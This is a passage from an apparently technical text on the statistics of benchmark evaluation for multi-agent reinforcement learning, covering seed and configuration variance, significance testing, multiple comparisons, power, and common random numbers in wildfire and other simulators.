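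Some repetition is still useful, because with one episode per configuration nobody can tell a hard configuration from an unlucky seed. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers, runs everything three times for this reason. A pilot with a few seeds per configuration is enough to estimate the variance between seeds and between configurations before the organisers settle the full design.

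Messing tested this kind of planning on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score. Asking every question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those of a plan that used the same budget to ask new questions first, then varied the prompt wording once the questions ran out.

### Adding training seeds

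A claim about a training method brings in another source of variation, because each training seed produces a different policy. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated the sources in a small grid world where an agent has to find a red ball. The model comes from generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that developed around exam scores and ratings. It splits the variation in a score among its sources and uses the parts to plan better tests. In the notation used here, with $t$ for the training seed, it is

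$$y_{tks} = \mu + a_t + c_k + (ac)_{tk} + e_{tks}.$$

The model is "crossed", meaning that every trained policy runs on every configuration. The term $a_t$ is how good the policy from training seed $t$ is overall, and $(ac)_{tk}$ is how much configuration $k$ happens to suit that particular policy. With $T$ training seeds, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{config}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train×config}}}{TK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{TKS}.$$

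Extra evaluation seeds shrink only the episode term. Extra training seeds shrink every term except the configuration term, and extra configurations shrink every term except the training term. So a method trained once and tested on a thousand configurations still has the full uncertainty of a single training run.

Part of this variance cancels when two policies face the same configurations. If a configuration has few passengers, both policies complete fewer trips on it, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared difficulty $c_k$. The difference still depends on how much the configuration suits one policy more than the other.

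That remainder can be large. In the made-up firefighting scores used earlier, policy A's lead over policy B was −12, +8 and +7 points on three configurations. Each score was exact, so A certainly leads by an average of 1 point on those three. But that average has a standard error of 6.5 points as an estimate of A's lead on new configurations, so B could easily be better overall.

The remainder counts as error when the claim is about new configurations, and only more configurations reduce it. When the claim is about a fixed panel, a set of configurations that stays the same for every policy, the remainder is part of what the organisers want to measure. Reveron-Fonseca therefore leaves out the map term when comparing networks on shared test maps but includes it for claims about new maps. With 64 test maps, no number of training seeds could have estimated one network's success rate on new maps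 to within 5 percentage points.

Brain-imaging researchers face this problem when they show volunteers a small set of stimuli, such as pictures, and draw conclusions about pictures in general. Some have run one analysis across volunteers and another across stimuli. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* explains that running both still produces more false positives than it should, and recommends a single crossed model that includes both sources of variation. In a benchmark, separate significant results over seeds and over configurations are therefore not a proper test of both.

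### Winning on every configuration

The sign test needs very little from the data, because it ignores the size of each win and only counts wins. If policies A and B were equally likely to come out ahead on a new configuration, the chance that A would win on all $K$ of them is

$$p = 2^{-K}.$$

If policies A and B are equally likely to win each configuration, independently of the others, A wins all of them with probability 0.125 for three configurations, 0.063 for four and 0.031 for five. Winning all three therefore can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however many seeds are run per configuration, but winning all five can. These one-sided values are appropriate only if the organisers decided in advance to test whether A is better than B. If they were testing for a difference in either direction, the values double and one policy must win all of six configurations. Allowing for one loss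 raises the one-sided requirement to eight configurations, since winning at least seven of eight has p = 9/256 ≈ 0.035.

In 2025, Zana Cyber beat every baseline on all three cybersecurity configurations. As evidence about new networks, three wins out of three against a baseline give a one-sided p of 0.125. A Wilcoxon test on the three configuration averages could not give a lower p, because three configurations allow only eight patterns of wins and losses.

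A t-test can give a p-value below 0.05 with three configurations because it uses the size of each lead. Zana Cyber's leads over the best baseline were 63, 32 and 46 points, which gives a two-sided p of about 0.03. But the test assumes that the leads follow a bell curve with a common spread, and three numbers are far too few to check this. There is also reason to doubt it here, because scores on the fully connected network are about double those on the other two. The result is encouraging for Zana Cyber but depends heavily on that assumption.

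### What a Wilcoxon test over seeds tests

Patino and colleagues ran their 2025 Wilcoxon tests separately on each configuration, using the scores from individual runs. On WS1, the test checks whether the score differences between two policies are symmetric around zero over the chance events WS1 can produce. A small p-value is evidence that one policy would also tend to beat the other on new WS1 seeds. It is not evidence about how they would compare on a map with more fires or slower refills.

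The Wilcoxon test can also disagree with the competition's ranking, which uses average reward. Suppose policy A beats policy B by 1 point on 80 seeds and loses by 10 points on the other 20, perhaps because it sometimes lets a large fire burn out. A's average is 1.2 points lower, yet the test favours A, with p at about 0.009, because it weights the differences by rank, and their ranks differ by much less than the tenfold gap in size. Krishnamachari warns that the test assumes roughly symmetric differences, but these are skewed. A confidence interval for the average difference is better suited to a ranking based on averages.

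### Fifty-seven comparisons

Seven policies ran in the 2025 wildfire track, including the four baselines. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so comparing every pair on three configurations takes 63 tests. BIT Student's crash on WS3 removes six, leaving 57. If all the policies had been equally good, a significance threshold of 0.05 would have produced almost three false findings on average.

Most of those tests had predictable results, because fighting fires is clearly better than standing idle. The close comparisons were among the University of Tehran, Markov Mayhem and the smallest-fire rule, with nine tests across the three configurations. If the three policies were equally good and the tests independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 37%. Patino and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, so repeated testing didn't produce a false positive there. But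 a single significant result among the nine would have been weak evidence of a real difference, and they mention no correction for the number of tests.

Bonferroni's correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/57 ≈ 0.0009 for the wildfire track. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. For three tests with p-values of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.03, only the first is significant under Bonferroni's method, but all three are under Holm's. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, rather than the chance of any false positive. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models,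 applies Holm's method or Benjamini–Hochberg to every pair of models, including pairs that a user might prefer not to report.

Organisers can avoid much of this cost by naming a few comparisons beforehand, such as each entry against the best baseline.

### How many seeds a given gain needs

A test with too few seeds will often miss a real difference. The number needed depends on the size of the difference, $\Delta$, and on the standard deviation between seeds, $\sigma$. With $n$ seeds per policy or training method, the difference between two independent averages has variance $2\sigma^2/n$. To have an 80% chance of finding a true difference at the two-sided 0.05 level, that difference must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

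$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calculated how many seeds are needed to compare training methods for language models, where the standard deviation between training runs was about 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 training seeds per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds. Few researchers can train each method 99 times, so claims of 2-point gains usually rest on far too few runs.

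Verma stresses that $\sigma$ must match the claim. For a claim about training methods, $\sigma$ is the spread between separately trained policies, not between saved versions from one training run or between test questions. The number of seeds required grows with the square of $\sigma$. In one of Verma's comparisons, a setup with about a third of the usual spread cut the requirement from 56 seeds to six or seven.

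For two finished policies on one configuration, $\sigma$ is the spread between episodes. Tehran led Markov Mayhem by 0.09 on WS1. Each average had a standard error of 0.16 over 256 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.6. If the lead is real, confirming it would take about 12,700 episodes per policy. That may be feasible in a fast simulator, but it would only show which policy is better on WS1, and the difference is too small to matter much.

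When both policies are run on the same seeds, the variance of the paired differences replaces $2\sigma^2$ in the formula and is often much smaller. The formula also works for configurations. In the made-up example with leads of −12, +8 and +7, the variance between configurations is 127, so detecting a true average lead of 5 points would take about 40 configurations. When the required sample is very small, the formula slightly underestimates it because it treats $\sigma$ as known.

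### When a fixed panel is enough

If the claim concerns only the configurations in the panel, however, they aren't a sample from a larger set, and the configuration term vanishes. A city with six taxi districts, each with its own configuration, may need only the policy that serves those six best. Wang accepts this reasoning for a driving test with published questions, and for important open problems whose solution is the goal.

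For a claim about the fixed panel, DLC's average has a standard error of about 0.045, which comes from episode luck alone. The figure of 0.06 is too large for that claim because the spread of all 213 scores includes the differences between configurations, and it is far too small for a claim about new configurations. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

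A fixed panel also changes how to allocate episodes. Every configuration needs some, and the noisier ones need more. DLC's standard deviation was 0.80 on one configuration and 0.29 on another, so the first should get almost three times as many. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of GPT-6 agents that operate robots, follows a similar plan. It runs 23 of its 42 tasks on four fixed layouts each, and those 23 are the tasks whose scores varied most in earlier rounds. *JustRUA* describes this set as a tool for comparing designs under fixed conditions, not as a substitute for the full evaluation.

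Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, treated even the seeds as fixed. They wanted to estimate the average over 4,400 planned runs, five for each of 880 coding tasks, with a budget of 1,100 runs. They ran every task once and a random quarter of the tasks twice, then used the disagreements between repeated runs to estimate how much the missing runs could change the average. For 15 of 16 model setups, this gave narrower confidence intervals on average than choosing 1,100 runs at random. These intervals apply only to the planned runs, and intervals for new tasks would also have to include the variance between tasks.

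A competition can therefore name the winner with the best average on three configurations with complete confidence. Patino and colleagues (2025) had a broader aim for their test scenarios, which was to measure "policy generalization under novel conditions". According to *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026), generalizing beyond the tested tasks requires an explicit model of how future tasks arise and results collected under that model. MOASEI has published no rule for generating its configurations, so even with many more of them, it would be unclear which population the average describes.

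## Shared seeds as paired comparisons when agents and tasks come and go

Organisers who can't run more episodes can still compare two policies more precisely by running both on the same evaluation seeds, a design called common random numbers. If seed 7 produces a lot of lightning, both policies will probably score badly on it, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of that shared bad luck. Sharing seeds reduces the effect of episode luck, but a general claim still needs just as many configurations. In an open system, policies that share a seed may still face different events, because putting out a fire early can change which random numbers the simulator uses afterwards.

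### The variance of a difference

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the scores of policies A and B on the same seed. The variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$, measures how strongly the two scores rise and fall together. If each policy runs on its own seeds, it is zero and the two variances simply add up. Shared seeds usually make it positive. These made-up firefighting scores show the effect:

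| Seed | Policy A | Policy B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| Average | 21 | 18 | 3 |

The variance is 60 for A's scores and 40 for B's, and the covariance is 44. The variance of the difference is 60 + 40 − 88 = 12. With separate seeds, it would be 100. If 20 seeds showed the same pattern, A's lead of 3 points would be 3.9 standard errors with shared seeds and only 1.3 with separate ones. Separate seeds would need more than eight times as many runs for the same precision.

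When the two variances are about equal, the saving depends only on the correlation $\rho$, which is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A paired comparison with $r$ runs is then as precise as an unpaired one with about

$$r_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{r}{1-\rho}$$

runs. With a correlation of 0.9, for example, confirming the University of Tehran's tiny lead over Markov Mayhem on WS1 would take about 1,270 episodes per policy instead of 12,700. The published averages don't reveal the actual correlation.

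### Twenty-two shared seeds

In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) measured these correlations in TaxAI, a simulated economy where 100 households learn how much to work and save while a government learns to set taxes. Sharma compared a government that could also pay every household a basic income with one that could not. Sharma ran both versions with each of 22 seeds, for a total of 44 runs. Each seed fixed the chance events in both training and evaluation.

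Sharma repeated the comparison for three government goals: raising GDP per person, reducing inequality, and both together. The correlation between the two governments' results was lowest, at 0.681, for wealth inequality when the goal was GDP. It was highest, at 0.993, for GDP per person when the government pursued both goals. The results for the combined goal were as follows, with inequality measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one household has everything):

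| Outcome | Effect of basic income | Paired 95% interval | Unpaired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth inequality | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income inequality | −0.022 | −0.044 to just below 0 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| GDP per person (hundred thousands) | −0.942 | −3.142 to 1.257 | −23.051 to 21.165 |
| Taxes as a share of GDP | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

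For GDP per person, the paired interval is a tenth as wide as the unpaired one. Matching that width with separate seeds would take about a hundred times as many runs. At the lowest correlation, 0.681, it would take about three times as many runs to match the paired interval.

Sharma reports 12 effects across all three goals. Four of the paired intervals exclude zero, and none of the unpaired ones do. The result for income inequality is weak, because its interval only just excludes zero and isn't corrected for the 12 comparisons. The fall in wealth inequality is more convincing, since it also appeared when reducing inequality was the only goal.

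Both columns of intervals are centred on the same estimated effects, so the unpaired intervals are what an analyst would get from the same experiment by ignoring the pairing. Competition organisers make this mistake when they run every entry on the same seeds but combine the standard errors as if the runs were independent, which loses the benefit of pairing.

The correlations were probably so high because the two governments were nearly the same program. Sharma suggests that learning settles into one of a few tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that a basic income only adjusts it. This is supported by the GDP results, where two governments with the same seed typically differed by less than 15% of the variation between seeds. MOASEI entrants submit finished policies with quite different designs, and organisers can share only the evaluation seeds between them, so the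 correlations there could be much lower.

### When pairing makes a comparison worse

Suppose policy A keeps its firefighters in the west of the grid, policy B keeps them in the east, and most of the lightning in any one episode strikes one side. Seeds that are good for A are then bad for B. In the made-up example, B might score 14, 26, 12 and 20 on the four seeds. Its average and variance are still 18 and 40, but its covariance with A is now −44. The variance of the difference rises to 60 + 40 + 88 = 188, almost twice the 100 that separate seeds would give.

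A paired analysis remains valid in this case, as Sharma points out, but it needs more runs. An unpaired analysis of the same scores would be wrong, because it would use a variance of 100 and produce an interval that is too narrow. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a study of shared random draws in the training of language-model agents, also gives a counterexample to the general claim that shared draws reduce variance.

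Organisers could use a pilot run to check whether the correlation is negative and, if it is, give the two policies separate seeds. This is harder with many entries, because every pair of policies has its own correlation. In a seven-policy track, a single shared set of seeds may improve the comparison for most of the 21 pairs and worsen it for a few. Sharing seeds is still a sensible default, because policies that face the same fires will usually do worse on the same episodes.

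### How one early success shifts every later draw

A random number generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers for each seed, and every request takes the next number. Many simulators use one sequence for everything, so two runs with the same seed have the same numbers but may use them for different events.

Suppose a simple wildfire simulator first draws one number for each burning fire, and the fire grows if its number is below 0.3. The simulator then draws one number for lightning, which starts a new fire if the number is below 0.2. Two fires are burning at the start. At the end of step 1, policy A puts out fire 1 and policy B doesn't.

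| Draw | Number | Use under policy A | Use under policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | Step 1: fire 1 doesn't grow | Step 1: fire 1 doesn't grow |
| 2 | 0.35 | Step 1: fire 2 doesn't grow | Step 1: fire 2 doesn't grow |
| 3 | 0.91 | Step 1: no lightning | Step 1: no lightning |
| 4 | 0.48 | Step 2: fire 2 doesn't grow | Step 2: fire 1 doesn't grow |
| 5 | 0.15 | Step 2: lightning strikes | Step 2: fire 2 grows |
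| 6 | 0.83 | Step 3: fire 2 doesn't grow | Step 2: no lightning |

Policy A has one fire fewer in step 2, so its simulator reaches the lightning draw one number earlier. It draws 0.15, and lightning strikes. Policy B draws 0.83, and no lightning strikes. Putting out a fire has no effect on the weather in this simulator, but the comparison makes it look as if it did. In step 3 both policies have two fires again and use three numbers per step, but B's run is still one number further along in the random sequence. Every later event gets a different number in the two runs unless another difference happens to cancel the offset.

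Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, work through the same problem with a vaccine example. If the vaccine saves person 1 from infection, the program skips the draw for that person's incubation time, and person 2's infection then depends on a different random number. They stress that each run is still a fair sample of the possible outcomes under its own scenario. Misaligned draws therefore don't bias either policy's average, but they weaken the correlation between the two runs. After the first difference, the runs may be little more alike than runs with separate seeds.

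Their example also suggests a test for simulators. A vaccine with no effect should leave every outcome unchanged, but if the program makes an extra random draw for each vaccinated person to check whether it worked, everything afterwards changes. An organiser could add a useless piece of equipment to a wildfire simulator, with one draw each time a firefighter uses it. If the scores change, the draws are misaligned. Unchanged scores are some evidence of alignment, but they don't prove that the draws stay aligned in every situation.

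### Giving every decision its own numbers

Disease simulations have the same difficulty as open agent systems, because people are born and die during a run. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) solved it for Starsim, a simulator of health and disease.

The first is a separate stream of random numbers for each kind of decision, such as whether a person becomes infected or how long an infection lasts. The program derives each stream's seed from the name of the decision and the overall seed. In the wildfire example, lightning would have its own stream, so an extra draw for fire growth could no longer affect the lightning.

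The second part keeps the streams aligned over time. At time step $k$, the program resets every stream to its start and then jumps it forward $k$ times, skipping a very large block of numbers with each jump. Step 12 therefore starts at the same point in the stream no matter how many numbers the run used in steps 1 to 11. The program may call each stream only once per step, and that call returns a whole list of numbers.

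The third part determines who gets which number on the list. Each person has a slot, numbered from 0. If the people in slots 0, 5 and 21 need a number, the program draws 22 numbers and uses the first, sixth and twenty-second. It discards the other 19, but a person's number no longer depends on how many other people need one.

Klein and colleagues draw a newborn agent's slot at random using a parent's slot, so if the same mother gives birth at the same step in both runs, her child gets the same slot in both. Numbering newborns in order of birth would bring the problem back, because one extra birth would change the slot of every agent born later. Two newborns occasionally get the same slot and therefore share some random numbers. A wider range of slots makes this rarer but leaves more random numbers unused. Fires on a grid are simpler to handle, because each cell can serve as a permanent slot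 for any fire that starts there.

Klein and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing this method with a single stream. Both versions used shared seeds, so the savings come from keeping the draws aligned rather than from sharing seeds.

| Comparison | Saving in runs for the same precision |
|---|---|
| Maternal deaths, 10% of mothers receive better care | 38-fold |
| Maternal deaths, 90% receive it | 3-fold |
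| Infections, 5% of people vaccinated | 10- to 30-fold |
| Infections, 90% vaccinated | About 20% |
| HIV infections averted by circumcision, after 5 years | 24-fold |
| The same, after 20 years | 2.3-fold |
| The same, after 50 years | 1.4-fold |

The savings shrink as the two runs diverge, either because the intervention affects many people or because its effects have had decades to spread. In a wildfire competition, the biggest savings should therefore come from comparing policies that act almost alike, as the University of Tehran's network and the smallest-fire rule may do. An idle team and an active one soon face completely different fires, but comparing them requires little precision.

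Aligned draws also make single episodes easier to interpret. The better maternal care in the simulation could only prevent deaths, and with aligned draws it never increased them. With a single stream of random numbers, noise could hide that benefit or make the care look harmful. Such noise can also mislead an organiser who replays one episode to find out why a policy lost.

Klein and colleagues warn that existing simulators may need substantial rewriting to use the method, and that anyone who later changes the code has to take care with every random decision. One of their algorithms for matching people into contacts also becomes very slow in large populations.

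### Naming the event behind each number

Buffalo and colleagues propose eliminating the sequence of random numbers. Their program calculates each number directly from the seed and a label for the event, such as "lightning, step 12, cell 5". The same seed and label always give the same number, so skipping one event doesn't change the number for any other.

Someone still has to decide which events count as the same. Suppose policy A sends firefighter 1 to the fire in cell 5 at step 12, and policy B sends firefighter 2. If the label contains only the step and the cell, both attempts get the same random number, and any difference in the outcome comes from the firefighters' equipment or the state of the fire. If the label also names the firefighter, the attempts get unrelated random numbers. Buffalo and colleagues discuss the same choice for a patient who sees a different nurse in each run, and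 conclude that it is a modelling decision a program can't make automatically.

In a competition, the shorter label seems better here because it cancels more luck, provided the simulator already accounts for every relevant difference between the firefighters. But a label can be too short: if it left out the step, cell 5 would get the same lightning number throughout the episode, so with a constant chance of lightning the cell would be struck at every step or never.

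### The random draws in free-range-zoo

MOASEI's wildfire simulator avoids the shifting problem in a simpler way. In free-range-zoo's *Source code for free_range_zoo.envs.wildfire.env.wildfire*, the simulator starts every step by drawing all the random numbers the step could need. It draws three for each grid cell, to cover a fire's growth or burnout, its decline when firefighters attack it, and the ignition of new fires. It also draws five for each firefighter, one each for suppressant use, equipment wear and refilling, and two for a change of tank.

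On a nine-cell grid with three firefighters, that makes 27 + 15 = 42 numbers per step. The count stays at 42 however many fires there are and however many firefighters have left to refill, because unburned cells and absent firefighters get numbers too. For a given seed, the ignition number for cell 5 at step 12 is therefore the same under every policy.

This holds as long as the generator advances by the same amount at each request and no policy uses that generator for its own random choices. It works because the configuration lists every firefighter who could take part and every cell that could burn, so the program can reserve random numbers for all of them in advance. A population with unlimited births has no such list, so Klein and colleagues needed their slots for newcomers.

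The blocks of random numbers also cover all the episodes that run in parallel, so organisers should use the same list of seeds for every policy. *Reproducibility and Random Number Generation*, a page in the documentation for the robot simulator ManiSkill, recommends one seed per parallel episode. The random numbers in an episode then don't depend on how many others run beside it, though generating them takes longer.

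Even with aligned draws, the same number can lead to different events under two policies, and the policies cause those differences. Suppose lightning alone ignites cell 5 with probability 0.1, and a burning neighbour raises that to 0.4. A draw of 0.05 ignites the cell under both policies, and a draw of 0.8 ignites it under neither. A draw of 0.3 ignites it only under the policy that left the neighbouring fire burning, so the other policy prevented the fire in cell 5. Buffalo and colleagues divide infections into the same three groups: unavoidable, preventable, and never going to happen.

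The cybersecurity simulator also draws a fixed number of random values at each step. According to free-range-zoo's *Source code for free_range_zoo.envs.cybersecurity.env.cybersecurity*, it draws one per node and one per agent, so a network with four nodes, three attackers and three defenders uses ten. If the organisers' attackers make random choices of their own, they need matching seeds as well.

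If aligned draws produced a correlation of 0.5 between Zana Cyber's scores and the best baseline's on shared seeds in this track, Zana Cyber's lead would be 2.7 standard errors instead of 1.9. That would support a claim about new seeds on the same three networks.

### How long the benefit lasts

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) measures how much shared random draws help in FLARE, a fire simulator with eight firefighting agents on a 64-by-64 grid. FLARE can save its state at any moment, including the state of its random number generator, and replay from that point with different actions.

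One experiment replayed a single step with and without one agent's attack on the fire to measure how much burning the attack prevented. When both replays used the same random draws, the variance of this measurement was on average 934 times lower than with separate draws. An attack can't increase burning within a step in this simulator, yet the measured benefit was negative in 47% of samples with separate draws. It was never negative with shared draws.

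The advantage of shared draws was much less decisive over a whole episode. Moghaddasi replayed each of an agent's 20 possible actions to the end of the episode and tried to rank them by their effect. Even with shared draws and 256 replays per action, the results were too noisy to rank the actions, partly because a single action often hardly matters. In the tests of four trained teams, all 20 actions led to identical results in 19 to 47 of 64 cases.

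Two complete policies can differ at every step, so the gap between their scores is usually larger and easier to detect than the effect of one action. But their fires also diverge more, so the 934-fold reduction doesn't show how much a competition would gain over a full episode. Organisers can find that out by calculating the correlation between the final scores of the policies they want to compare.

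### Arrivals written into a file

Ride-sharing has no random draws that could become misaligned. According to OASYS, actions always succeed, and a schedule in the configuration fixes when each passenger appears. The same passengers therefore appear at the same times under every policy, whatever the drivers do.

The drawback is that a deterministic policy gets the same score every time it replays a file. With MOASEI's 20 files per configuration, running such a policy 256 times would give at most 20 different scores, each repeated about 13 times. The sample size for episode luck would therefore be 20, and a paired comparison would have 20 differences.

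Only the arrivals are the same for every policy. The passengers waiting at step 50 depend on whom the drivers have already picked up, so two policies can face quite different sets of open tasks by then.

### Changes that policies cause

Organisers can make a change the same for all policies only if it doesn't depend on what the agents do. The three simulators contain both changes that depend on the agents' actions and changes that don't, sometimes within the same type of openness.

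| Change during the run | What it depends on | Can it be the same for every policy? |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger arrives | The schedule in the file | Yes |
| A defender loses its connection | A random number and who is connected now | Yes, with aligned draws |
| A firefighter's equipment wears out | A random number and its present condition | Yes, with aligned draws |
| Lightning starts a fire | A random number and whether the cell can ignite | Partly |
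| A fire spreads | A random number and which neighbours are burning | No |
| A firefighter runs out of suppressant | A random number and how often it fights | No |
| A firefighter receives a different tank | A random number and when it refills | No |

The entries for connections and equipment come from the programs' update rules, which use the current state and a random number but not the agents' actions. As long as each update reads only the relevant part of the state, defender 2 will drop out at the same step under every policy, and firefighter 1's equipment will wear out on the same schedule.

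Agent openness therefore differs between the two tracks, because absences in cybersecurity are outside events that every policy can face alike, while a wildfire policy largely causes its own. For example, policy A may fight at every step and have its firefighters run out of suppressant by step 3, while policy B saves suppressant for the larger fires and keeps all its firefighters available until step 9. Frame openness in wildfire depends only partly on the policy. Equipment wear comes from outside, but a firefighter gets a new tank only when refilling. Because free-range-zoo sets a probability of getting a different tank at each refill, a policy that refills more often changes tanks more often.

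A comparison should keep the changes that policies cause, rather than, for example, making both teams lose a firefighter whenever one of them does. Firefighters run out of suppressant because of how a policy uses it, and a policy that wastes it should score worse. But a wildfire score then combines two abilities, avoiding absences and coping with them. A high score doesn't show that a policy can cope with a missing teammate, because its teammates may rarely have been missing.

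To test that ability separately, organisers could schedule breakdowns in the configuration, as the ride-sharing files schedule passengers. For example, firefighter 2 could be out of action from step 30 to step 50 under every policy. free-range-zoo's wildfire settings have no option for this, so someone would have to add it. Ordinary refilling could continue alongside the breakdowns. Comparing scores on the same seeds with and without the breakdowns would show how much each policy's score drops when a teammate disappears.

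## Experiments on comparisons with few seeds

Shared evaluation seeds reduce the effect of luck in testing but not in training. Since 2017, several research groups have measured how easily a few runs can lead to wrong conclusions. Most repeated the same run many times, then checked what someone with only three or five of those runs would have concluded.

### The same program in both groups

Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used the TRPO algorithm to teach a simulated robot, HalfCheetah, to run. They trained it ten times with the same settings but different seeds, split the runs into two groups of five, and compared the groups' average learning curves. A t-test, averaged over the whole of training, gave p = 0.0016, although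 the groups differed only in their training seeds.

There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so a random split has at least a 1 in 126 chance of producing the most uneven grouping. That probability, about 0.008, is five times the reported p-value. Henderson and colleagues don't explain how they chose their grouping, so the experiment shows that five seeds can produce a convincing false difference, but not how often this happens.

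Results also depended on the code. Henderson and colleagues ran three public versions of TRPO with the same settings, and the average scores on HalfCheetah over five seeds were 1,939, 834 and 205. Running more seeds would measure such differences more precisely but wouldn't remove them, so a claim about TRPO has to specify the code.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) measured how often false differences occur. Its first example, like the previous one here, compared a program called DDPG with itself, using five seeds in each group. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gave p = 0.031. A bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the observed scores to see how much the averages move, also found a significant difference.

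They then took 42 runs of one program, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and tested each pair of groups. A test at the 0.05 level should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. With groups of five, the bootstrap test did so about 10% of the time, and Welch's test slightly more than 5%. The bootstrap's rate is too high because the spread of a few scores is usually smaller than the true spread, and the method doesn't correct for this. If scores followed a bell curve, its false-alarm rate with two groups of five would be roughly 12%.

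Tests with few seeds can also miss real differences. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG that explore in different ways. With five seeds each, the variants averaged 3,523 and 4,905, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1. The test would miss a true gap of that size 51% of the time with five seeds and 19% with ten. When they used ten seeds, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, with p = 0.0037.

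Planning a larger experiment from a small pilot can go wrong in the same way. Colas and colleagues give an example in which a researcher needs 17 seeds but plans for only seven, because five pilot runs happened to understate the spread by 40%. They therefore recommend at least 20 pilot runs and more seeds than the power formula suggests. This is sound advice, but 20 runs would exceed many researchers' budgets for the whole study.

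### A hundred runs and the interquartile mean

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues studied Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which a program gets only two to three hours of play per game. Published results mostly came from three or five runs, and researchers usually compared programs by their median score across games. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five well-known programs 100 times on every game. They then drew small random sets of these runs to see what other researchers might have reported.

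The medians varied so much that a reliable comparison needed 50 to 100 runs. They were also biased. For a program called SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the median with 100 runs, while SPR's average lead over a rival was only 0.08. The published results may also rank another pair of programs, DER and OTR, in the wrong order.

Some of the published gaps were unrelated to seeds. The developers of the program CURL scored it with a rule based on its maximum results rather than its final ones. When Agarwal and colleagues applied that rule to DER, DER's scores rose far above those published for CURL, and their own runs strongly favoured DER.

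They recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. To calculate it, a researcher pools the scores from all runs and games, sorts them, and discards the lowest and highest quarters. For $n$ sorted scores $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$, with $n$ divisible by four, it is

$$\mathrm{IQM} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=n/4+1}^{3n/4} x_{(i)}.$$

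A few extreme games can dominate an ordinary average, and a median uses little of the data. The interquartile mean is not dominated by extreme games and uses more of the data than the median. In the Atari tests, its confidence intervals were also much narrower than the median's.

The interquartile mean can also hide failures. Suppose eight training runs of firefighting method A score 0, 2, 30, 31, 32, 33, 34 and 35, and eight runs of method B score 28, 28, 29, 29, 30, 30, 31 and 31. Method A has the higher interquartile mean, 31.5 against 29.5, because the calculation discards A's two failed runs. A's ordinary mean is only 24.6, against 29.5 for B, so B is the better choice for someone with time for only one run.

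Pooling scores can also give configurations unequal weight when a benchmark has few of them. If there are three, each with the same number of scores, and their score ranges do not overlap, the interquartile mean discards three quarters of the scores on both the hardest and the easiest configuration. The middle one then receives two thirds of the weight. Rescaling the scores separately for each configuration, as Agarwal and colleagues did for each game, makes this imbalance less likely.

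### Cooperative multi-agent learning

Researchers studying teams of learning agents had similar habits. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning accepted between 2016 and 2022. A third gave no measure of uncertainty. Most relied on few training runs, and many did not report the number of evaluation episodes.

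Results for the same method differed widely between papers. Gorsane and colleagues compared published scores for QMIX, the most popular method in their collection, on one map of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark of small battles from a strategy game. Different software versions and training times explained some of the variation, but scores still differed after the researchers had accounted for these and every other detail the papers reported.

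They also showed how the choice of maps can change a conclusion. The benchmark's creators had published five runs of each method on 14 maps, and a reanalysis of all 14 confirmed that QMIX beat an older method called VDN. Gorsane and colleagues then kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a common kind of selection in the papers. On those six, the two methods performed equally well, and VDN learned faster. They picked the six to show this effect, so the example doesn't show how often an innocent choice would change the result. But a researcher who chose maps after seeing the scores could have made the same selection.

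### Practice in 2025 and 2026

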